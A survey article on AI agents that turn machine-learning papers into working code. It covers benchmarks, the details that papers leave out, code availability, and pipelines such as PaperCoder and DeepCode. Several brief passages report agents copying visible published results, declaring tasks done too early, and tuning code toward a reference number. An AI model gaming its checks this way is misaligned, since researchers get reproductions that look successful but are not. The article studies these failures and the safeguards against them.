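# Turning published AI research into working code with AI agents

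## What it takes to turn a paper into working code

In automated paper replication, an AI system reads a research paper, writes the code behind it, runs the experiments and compares the results with the published ones. Most of the work so far has been on machine-learning papers. Machine-learning experiments usually run entirely on a computer, so a system with command-line access can in principle redo all of the work. Researchers have also tried the approach on papers from economics, political science and biology.

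The systems that do this are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent calls a tool to read a file, write code or run a command, reads the output, and chooses its next call. The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test on 100 recent papers, used a deliberately simple harness consisting of a command shell, a tool for running jobs on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most machine-learning computation) and a fixed budget of GPU hours.

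An agent's success rate depends on its model, but it can also change a good deal with the harness. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents redo the analyses of 48 social-science papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better in the open-source harness OpenCode than in OpenAI's own Codex because it processed far more text in OpenCode, at a higher cost.

### From text to program

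A machine-learning paper usually contains a claim that one method beats another, equations or pseudocode for the method, tables of results, and some of the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each training step. A competent reader can follow the idea from that, but working code also requires decisions about everything else. Whoever writes it has to choose how to turn raw data into inputs, what values the parameters start from, which software library versions to install, and which random seed to use (the number that fixes a program's sequence of "random" choices). They also have to write the evaluation script, which calculates the percentages in the tables from the model's outputs.

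Authors rarely supply all of this. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) lists details that a paper's source files may lack, including seeds, sampled training sets, the optimizer's internal state, preprocessing conventions and plotting rules. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven kinds of documentation: code, data, the split between training and test data, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. Of the empirical papers from 2024, 43% documented at least five of these and 1.7% documented all seven.

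Some of the omissions are due to page limits, and others to the purpose of a paper. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) points out that authors write to convey ideas and findings to people, and a text that does this well can still be vague as a software specification.

Suppose a paper claims that an image classifier learns better if it skips the 10% of training examples on which it is doing worst, on the theory that many of them are mislabeled. Its table shows 91.3% accuracy on the test images with this rule and 89.8% without it. The paper specifies the dataset, the network, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the training data, which is 100.

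The agent reads the paper and lists the results it has to reproduce, which are two accuracies and the 1.5-point gap between them. Hans and Bilionis require such a list in their workflow, with each claim's location in the paper and a rule for judging whether a result matches the claim.

The agent then has to fill gaps in the paper, which doesn't specify whether the examples were ranked once, at every pass, or within each small batch that the network sees at a time. It also doesn't specify whether the images were randomly cropped and flipped, as is common, or whether the 91.3% came from the last pass or the best one. The agent finds an equation that sums over a batch, so it decides to rank within batches and records this as a guess.

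Planning is quick for a paper this small. The agent plans one file to load the data, one for the network, one for the training loop (with a switch that turns the skipping rule on and off), one for evaluation, and a separate list of settings. It writes the files and starts a short trial run, which crashes because a library has renamed a function since the authors used it. The agent fixes the call and trains the network six times, with three seeds for each switch setting.

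The three runs with the rule average 91.0% (90.6%, 91.0% and 91.4%), and the three without it average 89.9% (89.7%, 89.9% and 90.1%). The gain is 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 in the paper.

Whether that counts as success depends on the criterion. The new accuracy is well within half a point of the published one, and the rule helps, as the paper claimed. But the gain is about a quarter smaller than published, and three seeds are too few to tell whether the cause is bad luck or a wrong guess about the ranking. An agent that picks its criterion after seeing the results can nearly always find one they meet, so Salunkhe and colleagues fix the target result and the tolerance before any agent starts.

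### How often the authors' code is there

The authors' own code would settle most of those guesses, since it records what they did. Seo and colleagues looked for released code for papers accepted in 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences. They found it for 21.2% of papers at ICLR, 16.7% at ICML and 20.6% at NeurIPS, an average of 19.5%. They counted code as released only if the paper's abstract on the preprint server arXiv linked to GitHub, where many researchers post code, so a link in a footnote on the first page did not count.

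*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) searched the full text of papers from the same three conferences, tried to download every repository it found, and used a language model to inspect the contents. It found training or test code for about half the papers. Among 4,035 NeurIPS papers from 2024, the model identified a likely code link in 3,479. Only 2,621 of those links led to a downloadable repository, and 2,056 of the repositories contained training or test code. Some links were dead, some pointed to other people's tools, and some repositories held little more than a short description.

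This probably explains most of the gap with the higher figure from Coakley and colleagues, who report that 69% of empirical papers documented open code in 2024, up from 13% in 2014. They counted a paper if its text mentioned a link to the code, without checking whether the link worked.

Salunkhe and colleagues found code for an even larger share of papers, 77% of 687 from NeurIPS 2025. Of the 687, 33% came with everything needed to run them, and another 44% had code but not the trained model's weights (the numbers it has learned). Only 13% were empirical papers with usable data and no code. Their search included the supplementary files that authors upload with a submission, which the other counts could miss. But the 687 are only the papers that their automated classifier could fully verify, out of a sample of 1,000. If none of the remaining 313 had code, the share would drop to 53%.

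So "a fifth" is best read as a minimum. About half seems a fair estimate for the big machine-learning conferences, counting only papers whose code is actually available. Hicsonmez and colleagues see a "marked decline" in 2025, though their own counts look milder at most venues: ICLR, NeurIPS and the vision conference CVPR fell by one or two points, ICML rose slightly, and only the vision conference ICCV fell steeply. Code sharing is much less common elsewhere. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) reports that 12.2% of 3,967 articles that develop, update or validate statistical prediction models shared their code.

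Even at one half, people outside the original team have only a prose description of the method for thousands of papers a year. Hicsonmez and colleagues are familiar with the usual reasons for not releasing code: nobody had time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or the company does not want competitors to have it. They have little sympathy for the first two.

### Rerunning, replicating, and what the agent may see

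Running a paper's code and rewriting it from the paper's description are different tasks, but researchers use the terms for them inconsistently. Hicsonmez and colleagues follow the Association for Computing Machinery, which defines "reproducibility" as an independent team getting the reported results with the original authors' code and data. Kohler and colleagues follow a social-science convention in which "reproducibility" means using the same data, with old or new code, and "replicability" means using new data. Coakley and colleagues don't distinguish between the two terms.

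For work with agents the useful line runs between old code and new. Rerunning means executing the authors' released code to regenerate their results. Replication means writing the code anew from the paper and regenerating its results without the authors' code, which is also roughly how Hans and Bilionis use the word. (What Kohler and colleagues call "reproduction" is replication in this sense.)

Replication is the harder job for people too. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting the official code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Coakley and colleagues rely on a later study in which a team led by Odd Erik Gundersen reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. The difference is large, though both samples are tiny.

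Between rerunning and replication there are intermediate cases, and tests of agents differ mainly in how much they hand over:

- The authors' complete code. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun released code from papers whose results are known to come out. Recent models have all but saturated it, according to Salunkhe and colleagues.
- The authors' code with pieces missing. AutoExperiment takes the working repositories of four papers and deletes up to five functions, which the agent has to write back.
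- The paper alone. PaperBench gives agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, withholds the authors' code, and scores the result against a detailed list of requirements.
- The abstract alone. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents rebuild biological AI tools, compares this condition with access to the full paper.

Agents generally succeed less often when they are given less to work from. In *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, and the best agent on papers without code reproduced 15% of them.

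Studies differ on how much the full paper helps. Seo and colleagues had one model write code for ICML papers in a single attempt and a second model rate how closely it matched the authors' repository, on a five-point scale. Code written from the full text averaged 3.28, and code written from the abstract averaged 2.43. In *ReproBAIT*, the full paper helped modestly with one tool and not consistently with the others. The results may differ because *ReproBAIT* scores whether the finished tool works rather than how closely it resembles the authors' code, and because its agents also received training resources. An agent that knows the general kind of tool may be able to build a working one without knowing the authors' particular choices.

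A paper's results are worth withholding from agents, as well as its code. Kohler and colleagues let agents see the published results in early versions of their system, and the agents often just copied them. The later version gives agents a description of the methods and empty tables, with every result removed.

### From diagrams to agents

People tried to automate this job before language-model agents existed. In *DLPaper2Code*, Sethi, Sankaran and colleagues (2017) complained that only 101 of 567 papers at the 2016 NeurIPS conference had come with code. Their program worked mainly from images. It found the figures and tables that described a neural network's design, traced the boxes and arrows, read the labels with character recognition, and used hand-written templates to convert the resulting graph into code for two software libraries. They applied it to 5,000 papers. It extracted the content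 of artificial diagrams with more than 93% accuracy, but they had no correct code to check the results for real papers against. The generated code covered a network's design but not the experiments around it.

Language models made it possible to work from the prose instead. In 2025, PaperBench tested agents on the whole task, including the experiments, and Seo and colleagues released PaperCoder, which plans a repository before writing it. AutoReproduce, also from 2025, ran the experiments as well. More paper-to-code systems followed, including *ReproAgent* (2026). Also in 2026, Hans and Bilionis addressed the problem of agents declaring themselves finished too early. Their workflow keeps its records in files outside the model's memory and does not close a job until every listed claim has evidence behind it.

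## Recovering the details a paper leaves out

Researchers call a paper underspecified when it omits details that the code needs and that can change the result. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using the 8,921 requirements that PaperBench lists for replicating the 23 papers in its public release. A language model checked each requirement against the text of the paper. The text fully specified 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters (settings that researchers fix before training starts) accounted for 26.2% of the gaps. PaperBench fills some of these gaps by giving agents clarifications from the papers' authors.

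*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports the same problem in astronomy, where 11 of 13 papers from the journal *Nature* contained at least one ambiguity that allowed more than one way to do the analysis. The agents also often failed to notice that a detail elsewhere in a paper mattered for the calculation at hand, so some details that seem to be missing are actually in the paper.

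An experiment by Liu and colleagues also supports this. Agents replicating 15 papers scored 57.4% when they had both the paper and the authors' repository, and 64.4% when they had much the same material reorganized so that every setting was easy to find.

### What authors leave out

The most obvious omissions are settings. In *From paper to benchmark* (Theiler, Comito and colleagues, 2026), an agent implemented DegradAI, a 2025 method for diagnosing battery health. The agent found no optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters), learning rate or number of training passes in the DegradAI paper, so it used the defaults of the software it was working in, which were AdamW, 0.001 and 300. Using defaults produces a program, but nothing shows that the original DegradAI experiments used the same values.

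Papers also often leave out details of data preparation. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test built around missing details, includes filtering rules, label definitions, normalization procedures and train-test splits in this category. Hans and Bilionis found an example in a 2016 paper on SINDy, a method that finds equations of motion from data. The paper describes a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, but the materials contain neither the simulated trajectories nor the preprocessing conventions. Their agent could recover the form of the equations and the shape of the trajectories, but could not check the coefficients digit by digit.

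Authors also leave out what their subfield takes for granted. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PGL, a recommendation system that links each item to the items most similar to it. An earlier system, FREEDOM, builds these links once and keeps them fixed, while another, LATTICE, updates them. PGL's official code keeps them fixed, as FREEDOM does. A specialist would probably guess that, but either approach would seem reasonable to an outsider.

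Finally, some choices exist only in the code, sometimes without the authors having noticed. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a paper that gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while its released code uses 0.001. If the published results came from that code, a reader who follows the paper exactly will use a learning rate ten times too low. An automated search in the same project found 238 contradictions between papers and their code, though no human validated them. *SciCoQA* (2026) lists mundane causes of such mismatches, such as papers written by someone who didn't code the method, simplifications for readability, and late code changes that never reached the manuscript. In a bioinformatics case from *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), the authors had mistakenly uploaded an old version of the code that lacked one of the loss functions in the paper.

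### Three choices that decide the result

In machine health, the field that predicts when engines, bearings and batteries will fail, fewer than 1% of papers released both code and data, according to an audit cited by Theiler and colleagues. Papers in the field also often leave out three choices that matter a great deal.

The first detail to recover is windowing, which is how researchers cut a long sensor recording into short stretches. The stretches usually overlap, and the model processes one at a time. In bearing diagnosis, changing the overlap alone can substantially change the reported accuracy.

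Target construction means deciding what number the model should predict. For an engine, this is usually the number of cycles left before failure, but many researchers cap it because a healthy engine shows no sign of whether it has 200 or 300 cycles left. Suppose the cap is 125 and the model predicts 125 for an engine with 300 cycles left. The error is zero with the cap and 175 without it. Theiler and colleagues write that the choice of target can change the average error by a factor of ten.

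When a paper reports only that "we used 70% of the data for training," a reader can't tell whether the data was split before or after it was cut into windows. If the windows overlap and a researcher assigns them to training and test sets at random, near-copies of the test data end up in the training set. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids this by cutting the recording into separate chunks, assigning each whole chunk to one set, and only then making windows.

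Theiler and colleagues had an agent implement 16 machine-health papers in *Picid* (Telyatnikov, Theiler and colleagues, 2026), a shared framework designed to make explicit the choices a paper leaves unstated. For each of these choices, the agent writes an assumption record listing the part of the program it affects, the evidence in the paper (or a note that there is none), the chosen value and the reason. When a check fails, the agent looks for an assumption about the part that failed and revises it.

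The agent got code running for 14 of the 16 papers. Theiler and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the agent's versions of the published methods with that of standard networks on the same data, and the agent's version came first on only two papers. A plain LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, ranked higher on average. In one case, the error of the agent's version was more than 500 times the LSTM's.

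It's hard to tell why a method scores poorly here. The agent may have guessed the missing details wrong or made ordinary coding mistakes, or the published method may owe part of its advantage to a favorable split or target. The framework also uses its own windows, splits and batch sizes, even where a paper gives a different batch size. This makes the methods comparable, but a poor score is then not strictly a failure to replicate the paper.

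### Borrowing from related work

Most methods build on earlier ones, so a missing detail is often in an earlier method's repository. *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang et al., 2025) calls this inheritance the "paper lineage" and searches it automatically. The system takes a paper and an instruction that names the experiment to reproduce. One agent summarizes the paper and picks the three most relevant works from its references, giving priority to the baselines in the paper's main experiment. It then downloads and summarizes those works and copies any repositories they link to. A second agent extracts the useful files from the repositories and uses the summaries, paired with this code, as examples when it writes the new program.

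Zhao and colleagues measure success by the "performance gap", the difference between the new code's result and the reference result, divided by the larger of the two. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. On 13 papers, the average gap was 39.6% without the lineage and 31.6% with it. On a version of PaperBench that grades code without running it, the lineage raised the score from 44.1% to 48.5%. These gains are modest, and the performance-gap comparison used only one run per paper. Removing debugging and refinement had a much larger effect, increasing the gap to 88.8%.

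Human graders found that the generated code usually had the right overall architecture but often the wrong stride or padding (how far an image filter moves at each step, and what it does at the borders). Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training were also a problem. These errors are roughly what one would expect, since a cited paper's code uses that paper's stride, which may not be the one the agent needs.

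*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) processes the borrowed code more heavily and stores it in an "executable knowledge graph", which links papers to techniques and techniques to runnable modules. The system starts with the target paper and about ten related papers, found through the target's references and a web search, and discards papers without official code. A language model breaks each remaining paper into techniques, finds code that matches each one, and rewrites it as a separate module with a test and documentation. It drops any technique for which it finds no code. Only 52% of the modules ran at first, so the model debugs them until they all do. The agent looks at the target paper's outline in the graph while planning and fetches individual modules while coding.

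In a test on five PaperBench papers, again without running the code, the graph raised the PaperCoder system's score from 42.3% to 53.2% with one model. The effect varied widely. One agent gained 31 points on a paper about how a training method makes a language model less toxic, while another lost 5 on a paper about statistical inference from simulations. Tidy code that sounded related but was technically irrelevant easily misled the agents, so a second model now vets everything the agent retrieves. A new field may have no related papers to borrow from.

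Li and colleagues go further and ask what kind of knowledge is missing. They borrow three categories from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's work, and define each by what an agent needs in order to recover it:

- Relational knowledge can be recovered from the code of cited papers. PGL's fixed links are an example.
- Somatic knowledge is the practitioner's feel for what works. An agent can get it only by running the program and watching what happens.
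- Collective knowledge is the shared habits of a field, such as its standard preprocessing. An agent has to infer it from many implementations.

Their system, PaperRepro, has a stage for each. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers by how useful their code is likely to be, and the system keeps the top few. For each component of the target method, it decides whether to reuse a cited implementation, adapt one or write a new one. It scores the candidates by relevance and adds 0.15 for code that needs no changes. For PGL's links, FREEDOM scored 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and LATTICE, whose code needed adapting, scored 0.37, so the system correctly chose FREEDOM. It then repeatedly runs and repairs the program. For collective knowledge, it practices beforehand on 191 other papers, groups them into clusters of similar methods, and keeps rules that recur across a cluster and help on separate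 validation papers.

On 40 papers from 2025 onward, PaperRepro's average performance gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce running on the same model. PaperRepro's gap was largest on time-series anomaly detection (25.4%) and on recommendation from images and text (20.2%).

Removing one stage at a time gives some idea of where the gain comes from. On recommendation papers, the full system's gap was 10.8%. It rose to 21.8% without the borrowing stage, 36.9% without the collective rules and 49.6% without running and repairing. Turning off the filter on cited papers raised the gap to 44.3%, so unfiltered borrowing was worse than none, although the collective stage also depends on the filter. This fits the knowledge-graph result about irrelevant code.

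### Treating a gap as a hypothesis

Cited code can only suggest a value for a missing detail. Hans and Bilionis give their agent the paper's source files and any public data. The agent writes down each missing detail as a question, the assumption it made, the check or experiment that tests the assumption, and the evidence for the final choice. It produces this record along with the program, so another person can inspect and dispute it.

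They ran this workflow three times on each of four papers. The agent matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce, but they had no comparison group without the workflow, so it is unknown how much the workflow helped. Two of the papers are well-known 2017 works on neural networks that solve physics equations, and the model had probably seen code for them in training.

The agent has to set its criteria for a match before it judges a result, but it writes them itself, which is a weakness. Hans and Bilionis rechecked 39 numerical results against fixed limits based on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Two results that had originally passed fell outside these limits, one with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and the other with 16.4% against 10%. Repeated runs also varied a lot. The error in one coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014% in three runs that all counted as successes.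 Hans and Bilionis say that a pass doesn't show that the agent's program is the only one consistent with the paper.

### One paper, 64 programs

In the invented paper from the previous section, an image classifier skips the 10% of training examples on which it is doing worst. If three details are missing and each has four plausible values, then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs fit the description of the method.

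| Missing detail | Plausible values | Ruled out by reading | Ruled out by running |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to rank the examples | Once before training; before every pass; within each batch; by a running average of past errors | Once before training; before every pass | None |
| How to vary the training images | Not at all; flips; crops; flips and crops | Not at all | Flips alone; crops alone |
| Which accuracy to report | Last pass; best pass on the test images; best pass on a validation set; average of the last five passes | Best pass on a validation set | None |

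Reading the paper narrows the agent's candidate programs from 64 to 18. The paper says its rule needs no extra pass over the data, which excludes two ways of ranking. It also mentions "standard augmentation", so the training images were varied somehow. The training set included every image outside the test set, so there was no validation set. The code for a cited paper uses both flips and crops, which is good evidence that this paper's code did too, but doesn't rule out any of the remaining programs.

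The agent then looks for an experiment that isolates one detail. The published accuracy without the skipping rule, 89.8%, doesn't depend on the ranking, so the agent trains without the rule, with three seeds for each of the three remaining ways to vary the images. Flips alone give 87.9%, crops alone 88.6%, and the two together 89.9%. Under all three remaining ways of reporting accuracy, only the combination is within half a point of the published figure, which leaves six programs.

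Next it trains with the rule under each of the two remaining rankings, using three seeds for each. Comparing the ways of reporting takes no extra training, because one run supplies all three figures. The whole search has taken 15 training runs, compared with the 192 needed to train all 64 programs separately with three seeds each.

But the last six programs average between 90.9% and 91.3%, and three seeds of a single program ranged from 90.6% to 91.4%, so the published 91.3% isn't enough to distinguish them. Running more seeds might help, as might comparing the programs against another published result, such as the accuracy when the rule skips 20% of the examples. If neither works, it's most accurate to report all six as candidates.

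### Tuning towards the published number

Picking whichever program comes closest to the published result is quicker, but it can lead an agent to adopt a bad practice just because the number matches. Here the closest program ranks within batches and reports its best pass on the test images, which gives exactly 91.3% but means choosing a model by its test score. It also doesn't reproduce the published gain of 1.5 points. Scored the same way, the program without the rule gets 90.2%, so the gain is only 1.1 points.

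With enough freedom in filling in the missing details, a match is nearly guaranteed. If the 64 programs' accuracies were spread evenly between 88% and 92%, about a quarter of them, or 16 programs, would fall within half a point of the paper's 91.3% and count as replications. At most one of those would be the program the paper used.

PaperRepro's design carries this danger. After each run, its agent compares the result with the reference, proposes a change and tries again, until the gap falls below a threshold or the budget runs out. Li and colleagues then score the system by the same kind of gap. The 10% figure therefore shows that PaperRepro can reach the reference results, but it is weaker evidence that the system recovered what the original researchers did. It is still some evidence, because the loop also repairs crashes, and human experts rated PaperRepro's code 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness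 and completeness, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce's. Li and colleagues don't separate how much of the gain came from fixing bugs and how much came from tuning toward the reference results.

The published number is useful for finding errors. If a reproduction gets 60% where the paper reports 91%, something is broken. But the agent needs a reason for each change beyond its effect on the score, and some published results need to stay out of the search so that they can test the final code.

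The surest protection is to keep the results away from the agent, as Kohler and colleagues did with their emptied tables. Liu and colleagues propose publishing research in a form that makes this easy, with the experimental plan in one folder and the exact results in another. Theiler and colleagues have their agent write down the paper's claims before training. They also record whether the code works separately from whether the result agrees with the paper, to keep the agent from retrying a disappointing result as if it were a bug. Their protection looks incomplete, though, because the algorithm they print also lets the agent revise an assumption when the result doesn't match the paper.

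This gets harder when the paper and its code disagree. Suppose the paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the published results came from code that used 0.001. An agent that tunes towards those results may well arrive at 0.001. It will then match the code but not the method described in the paper, and someone who sees only the matching result won't know that the two differ. In such cases, *ReproBridge* keeps the paper's value and flags the discrepancy, with its location in both the paper and the code.

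## Planning and writing the repository

Once an agent has chosen a value for each missing detail, it still has to turn the method into files that work together. Asking a model for the whole program at once tends to produce something closer to a sketch. When Seo and colleagues gave a model the full text of each paper and asked for all the code at once, it wrote an average of two files and 15 functions. The original repositories for the same papers averaged 28 files and 122 functions.

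Seo and colleagues built PaperCoder as a pipeline, with a sequence of steps fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary agent chooses its own next step. At each step, a language model receives instructions for that step and the output of earlier steps. Later paper-to-code systems mostly follow the same general design and use PaperCoder as a baseline.

### From paper to plan to code

PaperCoder's first stage, planning, produces four documents. The model sees the paper and all the earlier documents when it writes each one. For the invented image-classifier paper from the earlier sections, they might look like this:

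- The overall plan lists what to implement: the dataset, the network, the rule that skips the worst 10% of examples, and the comparison with and without the rule.
- The architecture design lists the files. It also contains a class diagram, which shows the program's main components and their attributes, and a sequence diagram, which shows which component calls which when the program runs.
- The logic design describes what each file does and puts the files in order, so that no file comes before one it depends on. The data loader and the network come before the training loop, which uses both.
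- The configuration file collects settings such as the learning rate, so that a researcher can change them without editing the code.

In the analysis stage, the model writes a specification for each file, one at a time. Each specification covers the file's purpose, its inputs and outputs, what it needs from other files, and any steps the paper prescribes. For the training loop, the steps might be to take a batch of images, calculate the error on each one, drop the 10% with the largest errors, and update the network using the rest.

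The coding stage then writes the files in the planned order. The rule for file number *i* is:

cᵢ = M(R, P, fᵢ, aᵢ, {c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁})

Here M is the language model with its coding instructions, R is the paper, P is the set of four planning documents, fᵢ is the file to write, aᵢ is that file's analysis, and c₁ to cᵢ₋₁ are the files already written. So when the model writes the training loop as the third file, it can look up the data loader's real function names instead of guessing them. But the model writes the data loader before the training loop exists, so the data loader may lack something the training loop needs, and the basic version of PaperCoder has no step for going back to add it.

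Seo and colleagues tested the planning documents on ICML papers by adding them one at a time. The same model wrote the code and rated its fidelity on a five-point scale. The single-attempt method scored 3.28, and the overall plan raised this to 3.40. Adding the architecture design lowered the score to 3.13, which is worse than having no plan, because the model had a list of files but no order in which to write them. The logic design supplied the order and raised the score to 3.60, and the last two documents raised it to 3.72.

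### What the papers' own authors thought

The main test covered 90 papers from the 2024 ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, wrote the code and judged it against the papers' original repositories. PaperCoder's average score ranged from 3.68 to 3.83 across the three conferences. ChatDev and MetaGPT, general systems that simulate a software company with several cooperating models, scored 2.97 and 2.75 on the ICML papers. The papers were probably easier than average, since Seo and colleagues kept only those with fairly small repositories and then chose the ones whose code a model rated best.

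Seo and colleagues also had the judge score code using only the paper as a reference. On the ICML papers, PaperCoder's code scored 4.73 and the original code scored 4.80. The researchers take this as a sign that the two are close in quality. But PaperCoder's programs were less than half as long as the originals, so it seems at least as likely that this kind of judge is too lenient.

Human ratings are better evidence. Seo and colleagues asked first authors to rank several generated repositories for their own paper, and 22 of 25 preferred PaperCoder's, mostly citing completeness, clean structure and faithfulness to the paper. Most (92%) said the best PaperCoder repository would make reproducing the work easier than starting from scratch. The first authors found about 80% of the components they considered essential to the method in the code, and many of the errors were in data processing, which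 papers often describe poorly.

A first author knows better than anyone what the code should do. But the first authors compared PaperCoder only with ChatDev, MetaGPT and cut-down versions of PaperCoder, so their ranking is weak evidence of how PaperCoder compares with a good coding agent.

Seo and colleagues had to change an average of 0.81% of the lines to run the code for five papers, mostly to fix small problems such as outdated library calls. In a check of five repositories, four produced results that at least partially matched the paper, and one failed because of a badly designed loss function.

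On PaperBench Code-Dev, the version of PaperBench that grades code without running it, PaperCoder scored 45.1% with o3-mini, compared with 16.4% for the better of two simple agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 51.1% and 35.4%. PaperCoder's lead fell from about 29 points to 16 because the simple agent scored much higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Changing the model can matter as much as adding the pipeline. In *Enhancing Automated Paper Reproduction via Prompt-Free Collaborative Agents*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran PaperCoder on GPT-4.1 with no improvement to the pipeline. It scored 68.2% on the same test, 17 points higher than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

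Lin and colleagues then added a step that checks each plan and each file against the instructions that produced it, and the score rose to 78.6%. Seo and colleagues had already written prompts for checking the plans, which they designed for the 90-paper test. Those prompts helped on that test but lowered the PaperBench score from 68.2% to 65.5%. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is a general risk with pipelines because developers tune so many instructions by hand.

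### Files that disagree with each other

Files written separately can make different assumptions about the data they exchange. For example, the data loader might return pixel values from 0 to 255 when the network expects values from 0 to 1. The program may then run without an error message but train the network badly. PaperCoder guards against this by showing the model all the earlier code, but that code grows with every file, and eventually the model overlooks the important parts or they no longer fit in its context window.

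*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shortens both the paper and the code. One agent reads the paper section by section for its overall structure, while another copies out the pseudocode, equations and settings. A third agent combines their notes into a blueprint containing the file structure, a specification of every component, the required software, the order of work and a plan for checking the results. The coding agent then works from the blueprint instead of the paper.

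After writing each file, DeepCode adds an index entry with the file's purpose, the functions that other files can call, and the files it depends on or that will depend on it. It then clears the code from the model's context. For the next file, the model receives the blueprint and only the relevant index entries. DeepCode can also search related repositories for examples. When all the files are written, other agents look for missing or empty files and run the program in an isolated environment to fix errors.

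Li and colleagues tested the index against dropping the oldest messages when the context filled up, using five PaperBench papers and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On three of the papers, dropping messages scored between 33% and 43%, because definitions had dropped out of the context before the model wrote the files that needed them. The index raised these scores to between 70% and 92%. On the other two papers it added 10 points.

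DeepCode scored 73.5% across all 20 PaperBench papers, which Li and colleagues compare with PaperCoder's 51.1%. DeepCode's use of a newer model probably accounts for most of this 22-point difference. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while PaperCoder ran on the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li and colleagues also ran DeepCode on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored between 48% and 57% on three papers, close to PaperCoder's average.

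### Details that disappear in the summary

A blueprint saves space, but a coding agent that works only from the blueprint can't implement anything the blueprint leaves out. Even PaperCoder, which shows the model the full paper at every step, loses details. One of its test papers, *Universal Neural Functionals*, describes a network layer with one component for every valid way of dividing a set of indices into groups. PaperCoder's code implemented only one of these components, so most of the layer was missing.

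Liu, Pham and Yoon (2026), in *PaperCompiler*, use this example to argue that free-form plans are too easy for a model to reinterpret. Their system turns the paper into a detailed specification for the whole repository before it writes any code:

1. It records each detail with its location in the paper and labels it as stated, inferred, left to an outside source or unresolved. It copies material that summarizes badly, such as prompt templates and algorithm listings, word for word.
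2. It groups the details into requirements. Each requirement states what the code must do and which simplifications would weaken the method.
3. It makes one file responsible for each core requirement. For data that passes between files, it records which file produces the data and which files use it.
4. It writes the files in order. For each one, the model sees that file's specification, the code so far, and the specifications of later files that will depend on it.

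The last step lets the model look ahead, which PaperCoder does not. On the same 90 papers, with o3-mini writing the code for both systems, PaperCompiler had an average fidelity score of 4.15, compared with 3.65 for PaperCoder. It used 1.71 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per repository, while PaperCoder used 0.98 million. On nine papers, removing the requirements lowered PaperCompiler's score from 4.38 to 3.86, and removing the file specifications instead lowered it to 3.92.

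Liu and colleagues also sorted the judge's criticisms of PaperCoder and PaperCompiler, about 2,600 for each. The share describing a missing core component fell from 12.3% for PaperCoder to 6.8% for PaperCompiler, and the share that the judge rated as highly severe fell from 13.2% to 6.1%. However, the share about mismatched interfaces rose from 2.3% to 4.0%, which is surprising because PaperCompiler plans the connections between files carefully. Perhaps the model makes more mistakes when the interfaces are more detailed.

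*ReproAgent* takes a similar approach and adds a way to trace each requirement into the finished code. It calls its list of requirements a contract. One example comes from a paper that uses elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages a network from changing parameters that mattered for an earlier task. The entry in the contract quotes the formula for the penalty:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

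Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θ*ᵢ is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter mattered. The entry requires the code to calculate every Fᵢ, add the penalty to the training loss, and set λ to 10,000. It also cites the relevant paragraphs of the paper and specifies the type of file that should contain the code.

In ReproAgent, each requirement has to pass four checks. It must belong to a part of the plan and to a specific file, the finished file must come with a record of which lines implement it, and a reviewing model must compare the code with the paper. If a check fails, ReproAgent writes a repair ticket listing what to change and which working parts to leave alone. The contract also links requirements to code from related repositories that could help implement them.

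With Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent scored 39.7% on the 20 PaperBench papers, compared with 30.5% for AiScientist, another system for machine-learning research, and 19.3% for a simple agent. Leaving out the requirements lowered ReproAgent's score by 14.1 points, and leaving out the related code lowered it by 18.1, to just above the simple agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent scored 73.7% and DeepCode scored 73.5%. This is a tie, because ReproAgent had only one run per paper and each system did better on ten of the 20 papers.

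### Plans that go stale

The systems described so far settle the main plan before they write the code, and ReproAgent, by design, freezes its list of requirements at that point. But some problems only appear while the agent is writing the code. In the classifier example, the plan might have the data loader return images and labels. If the agent later decides to rank images by a running average of their past errors, every image also needs a permanent ID, and the program needs somewhere to store the averages. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in DeepCode, whose coding agent has to work around a wrong blueprint or fail.

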